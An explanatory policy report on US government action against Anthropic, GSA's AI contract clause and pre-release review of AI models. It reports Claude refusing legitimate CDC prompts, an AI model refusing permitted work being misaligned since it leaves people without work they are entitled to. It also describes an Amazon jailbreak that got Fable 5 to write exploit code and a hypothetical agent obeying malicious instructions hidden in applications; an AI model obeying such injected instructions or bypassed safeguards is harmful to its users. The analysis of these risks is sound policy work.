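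The first court decisions differed. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking every action challenged before her, but on April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

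### Why Judge Lin called it retaliation

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without those statements.

Lin relied heavily on the government's words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", and Michael had cited its behaviour in the press as a reason for distrust in his memo. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern in that time. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result.

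The government answered that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had stayed silent. Lin rejected this partly because the government had said in a filing in her court that Anthropic could secretly alter its models regardless of the contract. She concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

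That step in her reasoning is open to question. On February 24, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic only if it refused the term, so he evidently thought its acceptance would settle the matter. He issued the ultimatum before Amodei publicly refused, though after weeks of press coverage and a long essay in which Amodei called for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic might well have lost its Pentagon business for the refusal alone. But a contract dispute is a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military contractor's private business, or why Trump banned it from agencies with no role in defence.

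Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read "sabotage" and "subvert" to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order barring contractors from commercial dealings with the company.

The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. Section 3252 allows an exclusion only if milder measures are not reasonably available, and the Secretary must explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters discussed none. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

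Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

### The dispute over "manipulate"

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that openly limiting a product could count as a supply chain risk under the 2018 act.

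Katsas used ordinary dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). He read "manipulate" a product as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and "deny" a function as "to decline to grant or allow" it. On this reading, Anthropic poses a supply chain risk because it controls what Claude will do and wants to withhold certain uses from the military. Katsas assumed that Anthropic's motives were good, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

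Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she argued that it meant subverting a product through deception. She thought the act did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. At the hearing in May, she had said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

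The text gives each side some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law says "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Both choices favour Katsas. However, if manipulating a product includes any control over how it works, nearly every software company manipulates its own products. The word would then cover almost everything else on the list, and it would be odd for Congress to mention sabotage separately. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

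Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The two courts still disagreed on the constitutional questions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It also held that the need to act quickly justified excluding Anthropic before giving it a hearing. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, considered the company's reply and refused on June 3 to change the decision.

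### Could Anthropic change Claude after delivery?

Michael first feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic said it couldn't, and the government produced no evidence otherwise. Once the Pentagon or its contractor installs a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic has no access to it. By late March, the government had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with an installed model and was instead arguing that it might tamper with a future one.

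That fear is harder to dismiss because Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, not by patching it like ordinary software. Each new model reflects the company's choices about what Claude should refuse. The Pentagon could avoid those choices by keeping its existing model, but the majority replied that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". AI improves so quickly that an army with a two-year-old model could be at a serious disadvantage.

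*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also pointed to cases in which Claude had refused tasks that government users wanted. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude and it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A public health agency may have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and the case shows that a model's training can get in the way of legitimate government work. But it is weak evidence of sabotage, because the agency was using a version designed for the public.

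Lin thought testing addressed the risk. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Testing would probably catch a model that refuses ordinary military tasks, but it is less reliable at catching a deliberately hidden flaw. Still, the government offered Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so the risk of hidden flaws would be an equally good reason to exclude Claude's replacements.

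### Appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to a different appeals court, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

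For now, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands, but Lin's ruling blocks the older designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### What agencies removed

Civilian agencies began restricting Anthropic's models within hours of Trump's post on February 27. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Over the next few days, the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks for all its users. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. A few agencies did nothing, including the Social Security Administration.

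These steps show how fast a government can stop using a chatbot when the president orders it. They were binding for only a few weeks, until Lin's injunction suspended them on March 26. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly letting government staff and contractors continue to use Claude. GSA signed a new discount agreement with Anthropic in October.

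It is less clear how widely the Pentagon removed Claude. The 180 days would have run out in early September, but Lin's injunction had blocked part of the legal basis for the removal order. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin's order describes instructions to remove Claude but doesn't give the number of systems from which the Pentagon removed it.

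### Contractors and Anthropic's losses

Contractors had a harder problem than agencies because many had built Claude into their products. Trade associations told Lin that the orders had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Some companies had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Others did not know what to do about work Claude had helped produce, such as code already in a product.

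More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders. The orders also affected work outside defence. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It expected this to reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the estimate, but it was Anthropic's own forecast and assumed that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would stand. The exclusion that survived is narrower, so the loss should be smaller. Government lawyers noted that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because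 her injunction was protecting Anthropic by then.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling renewed the uncertainty. The exclusion covers Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including when contractors put it there. But a company may find it hard to prove that none of its Pentagon work depends on Claude. In October, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that follows this advice might drop Claude as a precaution, even from work the exclusion doesn't cover.

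### Rivals' terms and continued contact

Axios reported that other AI companies accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, and Lin's order doesn't reproduce OpenAI's contract, so his description is poor evidence of how much protection the safety layer offers. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

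The rivals' acceptance reduced the cost of the exclusion to the Pentagon, which could offer their models on GenAI.mil instead.

Even so, officials kept seeking Anthropic's help. In a memo on March 2, Michael called the company an "unacceptable" threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's order also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

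In April, Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos and a project to use it for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

Lin treated these contacts as evidence that officials didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The March 4 email strongly supports her view, since nobody would normally rush to sign a contract with a company they expected to sabotage its product. The work on Mythos is weaker evidence, because a government could reasonably use a model to find flaws in its own software while refusing to depend on the same company in combat.

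### The argument for each side

The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that can refuse or alter a function it needs, because commanders can't predict everything they will have to do in a war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. Having to make that call during a missile attack could cost lives. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

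Another argument concerns who should decide what the military may do. Congress and the courts set its limits, and voters can remove the president who commands it, but Anthropic's executives answer to none of them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

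Anthropic argues that a law against sabotage should not punish contract terms a company states openly. A hidden flaw is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it. The Pentagon had known about these two restrictions for two years, could plan around them, and could buy from another supplier. Anthropic also believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a supplier that knows its product's weaknesses should be able to say so without being treated as a national security threat.

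Henderson warned that the company supplying Claude's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, similarly objected that the ruling undermines companies' freedom to set their terms and creates uncertainty for any firm that wants to sell to the military.

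Both sides agree that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, and much of their practical disagreement is therefore about contractors. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contracts with Anthropic, Claude could still have reached Pentagon systems inside other companies' products, as Kaspersky's code did. Lin suggested that the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor could deal with this. But the rule she cited exempts subcontracts for commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude.

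The Pentagon could also have limited the ban to contractors' use of Claude in particular military systems. The majority said the Pentagon did not have to, because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. That is a good reason for a broad rule covering weapons and command systems, where a refusal by Claude could be disastrous, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to draft a training manual, which staff could finish without it.

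## What do federal contracts now require of AI vendors?

GSAR 552.239-7001, the GSA contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026, mainly governs how vendors handle government data, how agencies may test a model, and what vendors must disclose when the model changes. It also carries out part of a 2025 executive order on political bias in AI. The first draft, published on March 6, would have required every company selling AI through GSA to accept terms similar to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand, over which its talks with Anthropic had collapsed a week earlier. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of that dispute. GSA dropped the requirement in its second draft, in June.

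### The order on "unbiased AI principles"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires that a model not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

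The first principle is easier to test because an agency can check a model's answers against known facts. The order doesn't define "ideological dogma," so two officials could disagree about whether an answer on affirmative action broke the rule.

In its December 2025 memo M-26-04, OMB told agencies how to apply the order. The memo lets vendors show compliance largely through documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card (a summary of how a model was built and tested), and through a channel for users to report bad answers. Agencies must also write the principles into their contracts. Under the order itself, the vendor pays for removing the model if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem.

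An older OMB memo on AI purchases in general, M-25-22 of April 2025, directs agencies to stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent, to avoid dependence on one supplier, and to favour American AI. According to the law firm Bradley (2026), the memo also directs all agencies to adopt requirements similar to those in GSA's clause.

### Products and data

GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if a large language model is a material feature and the product handles government data. If an agency buys a product but doesn't need or use its AI features, the clause drops out of the contract automatically, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

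Both drafts gave the government ownership of what its staff type into a model and what the model produces, and barred vendors from using either to train their models. Will describes the final changes and mentions no weakening of these terms. Hosting, support and security companies may see only as much government data as the contract requires.

The final text also defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. For example, a record showing that a bank regulator's staff had looked up one lender hundreds of times in a week could reveal an unannounced investigation, even if nobody outside the agency saw the model's answers. The definition closely follows a test that procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman proposed at GSA's July hearing, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: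 Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

When a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it custom-built for the agency, including backups and "fine-tuned model weights". It must also record the deletion in writing. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) advises buyers to agree on the format of that record before signing, since a vendor might otherwise list only the uploaded files.

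For AI agents, the vendor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The clause includes the caveat that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The caveat is sensible because an agency could otherwise mistake the summary for proof of why an agent acted.

### Testing, suspension and costs

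An agency may run its own automated tests on an AI system as its staff have it set up. This is more useful than testing the model alone, because a vendor's filters and standing instructions can change how the model behaves. The agency may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and the vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy prevents a vendor from training its model to pass the test, but it also makes a bad result hard to contest.

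The final clause gives GSA a broader right to suspend a model than the drafts did. Under the March and June drafts, GSA could suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance problems. The final wording lets GSA suspend a model at any time and no longer ties the suspension to a fault.

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor may have to pay decommissioning costs, the cost of taking the model out of service. GSA capped these costs at 25 percent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the vendor would owe at most $500,000, even if moving the agency to another model cost more.

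The clause gives agencies time to test a replacement model before they lose the old one. The vendor must make reasonable efforts to offer both models at the same time for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If the vendor resells another company's model and that company retires it, the vendor must notify the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava points out that an agency without its own tests gains little from this overlap.

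### Seven days to report weaker guardrails

A vendor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same deadline applies to a change that materially increases bias or makes the model less capable or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects it found.

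In ordinary use, guardrails are the training, filters and instructions that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Behavioural constraints are limits on what it does unprompted, such as asking the user before it deletes a file. On that reading, a vendor would probably have to report:

- a new version that complies with many more requests for malicious code;
- a looser setting on a filter that screens users' questions;
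- an update that lets an agent send emails without asking first.

Other weaknesses seem to fall outside the duty. If researchers discover a new jailbreak that works on a model the vendor hasn't touched, the guardrails themselves haven't changed. The same is true if the guardrails were already poor when the agency bought the model. A small decline might not be "material", and none of the published accounts of the clause gives a numerical threshold. Making a model refuse more often strengthens its guardrails, so the vendor would have to report that change only if it made the model materially worse at its job.

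The deadline runs from the day the vendor identifies the change, so the agency may already have been using the weaker model for weeks. This also gives vendors some incentive to test less, because a vendor that tests every update carefully will find more to report, and one that never tests may never trigger the deadline. The government's right to run its own tests is the main check on this.

The March draft, which introduced the seven-day duty, did not require an agency to act on a notice or to warn other agencies that use the same model. Neither Will nor Zava reports such a requirement in the final text. An agency that receives a notice can test the system, ask for more documents, suspend the model, or carry on as before. Terminating for cause would be harder, because a vendor that weakens a guardrail and reports it on time has complied with this term. Hiding the change breaches the clause,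 and if the breach is material, the vendor must report that too, within 72 hours.

### A hypothetical update

In a hypothetical case, an agency uses an AI agent to sort grant applications and email the applicants. On March 1, the vendor releases an update that makes the agent faster, partly by letting it send routine emails without staff approval. On March 4, the vendor finds in its own tests that the agent now obeys 9 percent of malicious instructions hidden in applications, up from 2 percent.

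The vendor must send its notice by March 11, when the agent will have been reading applications from strangers for ten days. In the notice, the vendor should report both the missing approval step and the higher rate of hijacking, explain that the change was meant to increase speed, and describe the test. The agency could test its own system with a few hundred fake applications containing hidden instructions, and suspend the agent until the vendor restores the approval step.

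Slightly different facts would change what the vendor had to report and when. If it had run its test on February 20, before the release, it would arguably have identified the problem then, and the notice would be due on February 27, in time for the agency to prepare. If the rate had risen only from 2 percent to 2.2 percent, the vendor could argue that the change wasn't material, though removing the approval step would probably still be material. If the vendor had never tested for hijacking, it would have to report only the missing approval step, and the agency might not learn about the more serious fault until somebody exploited it.

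### What vendors won

GSA published its second draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until August 3, receiving more than 75. It published the final text on September 28.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Products in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools |
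| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US companies, with limits on foreign control | Limits remain, with an exception for fully open models |
| Political content | No "ideological dogmas" | Principles kept, with more explanation | List of principles cut, but testing for "unsolicited ideological content" kept |
| Refusals under the vendor's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
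| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped, at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Companies bound besides the main contractor | Any company providing the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

Vendors got what they wanted in most of these rows, but not all. The June exception for word processors would presumably have exempted many everyday office products, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document tools. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had asked for a phased introduction, but GSA gave companies three weeks.

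The comments were mostly about who should be responsible for a model that one company builds and another sells. The June draft would have extended duties to developers that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, objected that a developer may never receive government data and so can't protect it. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

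Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its software, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing in part that GSA had no authority to issue one for the whole government. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Microsoft, Nvidia, and Palantir were among more than 230 companies that signed a July letter urging the protection of open-weight models.

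GSA's final clause is closer to Nvidia's position than to Palantir's. A developer that only publishes its model's weights and never handles government data has no duties, while the main contractor stays responsible and must make best efforts to vet its subcontractors. If GSA had accepted both companies' arguments in full, nobody would have been responsible for an open model's behaviour. The clause is reasonable for a model that a contractor downloads and runs itself, because the weights can't change unless the contractor changes them. It is harder on a contractor that relies on a model hosted by another company. The host has its own duties if it handles government data, but the contractor may still learn about a weakened guardrail only when the host reports it.

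### Fully open and open-weight models

A contractor doesn't have to pass the clause's rules on foreign origin and control down to the supplier of a "fully open" model. GSA treats a model as fully open only if its developer has published the design, the weights, the code and the data used to train and test it. Open-weight models, which come with their weights but not their training code and data, don't get this exception.

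The distinction makes some sense because outsiders with the training data can look for material that might have taught a model to insert flaws or repeat propaganda, while they can learn very little about this from the weights alone. But few of the most capable downloadable models are fully open. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models are only open-weight, so the foreign-control rules could keep them out of products sold through GSA, even though the Department of Homeland Security's exclusion order names only DeepSeek.

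### How civil society groups reacted

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), two digital rights groups, had signed a joint letter opposing the "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT called the final clause "a significant improvement" with less room for "political weaponization", though he thought an official could still stretch the words "accuracy" and "objectivity" to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

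Tillipman welcomed the removal of the principles and said it showed how unworkable they had been. GSA couldn't remove them completely because the executive order still binds it. Vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks.

McSherry's objection is the more serious one in practice. Because an agency can now suspend a model at any time and test for a quality that nobody has defined, a vendor that wants to keep its contract may adjust its model's answers to suit the administration even if no one orders it to.

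### May a vendor refuse a lawful use?

The March draft would have licensed the government to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. For example, a vendor whose contracts banned surveillance work would have had to drop the ban and probably switch off any filter enforcing it. It would not have had to change a model that had learned in training to refuse such work.

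In June, GSA removed the ban on refusals and limited the licence to each contract's purpose, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), a Wiley Rein alert. Neither Will nor Zava reports that the final clause restored the ban, and neither describes a list of lawful uses that a vendor may refuse.

That omission probably favours vendors, but only slightly. The clause overrides a vendor's terms only where the two conflict, so a usage restriction should still apply if the clause doesn't address its subject. An agency that dislikes the restriction can still negotiate different terms, suspend the model or buy from a rival. The final clause also doesn't prevent the government from treating a company's restrictions as a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

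### No government-wide rule yet

The GSA clause applies to contracts that GSA awards, though other agencies buy through many of them. GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in November 2026. GSA has also promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but hasn't set a date.

A rule for every agency would have to come from the FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Council has not issued a general AI clause, and in late October contractors and lawyers were still urging it to set standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The draft FAR rule of June 2026 deals with banned suppliers and cloud security but leaves out most of what GSA's clause covers, including the seven-day notice.

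Agencies that buy AI through their own contracts must still follow the executive order and OMB's memos, but they write their own terms. A vendor could therefore have to warn one agency, but not another, that an update weakened a model's guardrails. Some companies told GSA in August that they might seek government business outside its contracts if the terms stayed too burdensome. Doing so would also let them avoid the seven-day duty, as long as only GSA uses the clause.

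## Have governments begun to approve AI models before release?

China has required companies to get government clearance for public AI chatbots since August 15, 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. These rules determine which chatbots ordinary people can use, whereas GSA's contract clause binds only companies that sell to the government. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and the White House got OpenAI to delay the public release of one of its models.

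### China's filing system

The Chinese rules apply to services for the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include any general chatbot. They exempt research and companies' internal use.

A company first assesses its own service, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits its test results, test questions, a list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Officials question the model themselves and can ask for changes before the national office decides. A service that passes gets a filing number, which it must display. A company that builds an app on another company's approved model can use a simpler local registration.

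China's cybersecurity standards committee published guidance on the tests in February 2024. It listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and inaccurate answers. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers checked answers to a random sample of 1,000, and at least 90 percent had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones, which prevented a company from passing with a chatbot that refused to discuss China at all.

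These tests mostly concern what a model says. They probably help explain why DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects such as Tiananmen Square. They are less useful for judging what a model can do, so a chatbot that passes them could still be very good at breaking into computers.

The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of services that pass, but not their test results or the names of those that fail, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

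The system delayed the first chatbots considerably. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until August 31, partly because officials were still writing the rules. The hundreds of later approvals show that the system did not stop Chinese companies from releasing chatbots, though they don't show how long each one waited.

Foreign chatbots fared worse in China, and no American lab's chatbot was among the early approvals. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply with the rules. But the filing system is only part of the reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve users there. Apple chose a local partner, and Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that his company's AI would run on iPhones sold in China.

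In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that the United States could end up with a similar system. It argued that a government that can block a lab's revenue can extract concessions from it, which might concern safety at first and speech later.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026, after weeks of argument within the administration about how strict it should be. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before a company shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed up to 30 days.

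The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

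- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early.

The 30 days end when the company releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. For example, if a company planned to give partners a model on September 1 and release it publicly on September 20, the government could have access from August 2, seven weeks before the public.

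The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security noted that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway, because it invoked no statute that would support one, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law that was already available to it.

### Eighteen days under export controls

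Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was for selected partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could access either model. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

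Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name a general danger without describing the evidence for it.

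The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that older and weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, because they could have used a different model.

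On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not explain the phrase. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

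By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, and it now promised them broader early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. This commitment may matter more than the classifier because it applies to future models.

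### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence users. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

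The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software this way was not an export, and companies had relied on those opinions since then. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found the worldwide scope unprecedented, because the military intelligence rule names particular countries. But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern.

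On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard he had applied and whether he had tested other companies' models against it. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first and what it would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

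An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The 2018 act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies in court, which makes such a case harder to win. The government lifted the controls before any court had publicly settled whether a model is an export.

### OpenAI's limited release

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

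OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said this arrangement should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, during which the company had made many changes.

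Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That accurately describes the June order, but according to Axios' source, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

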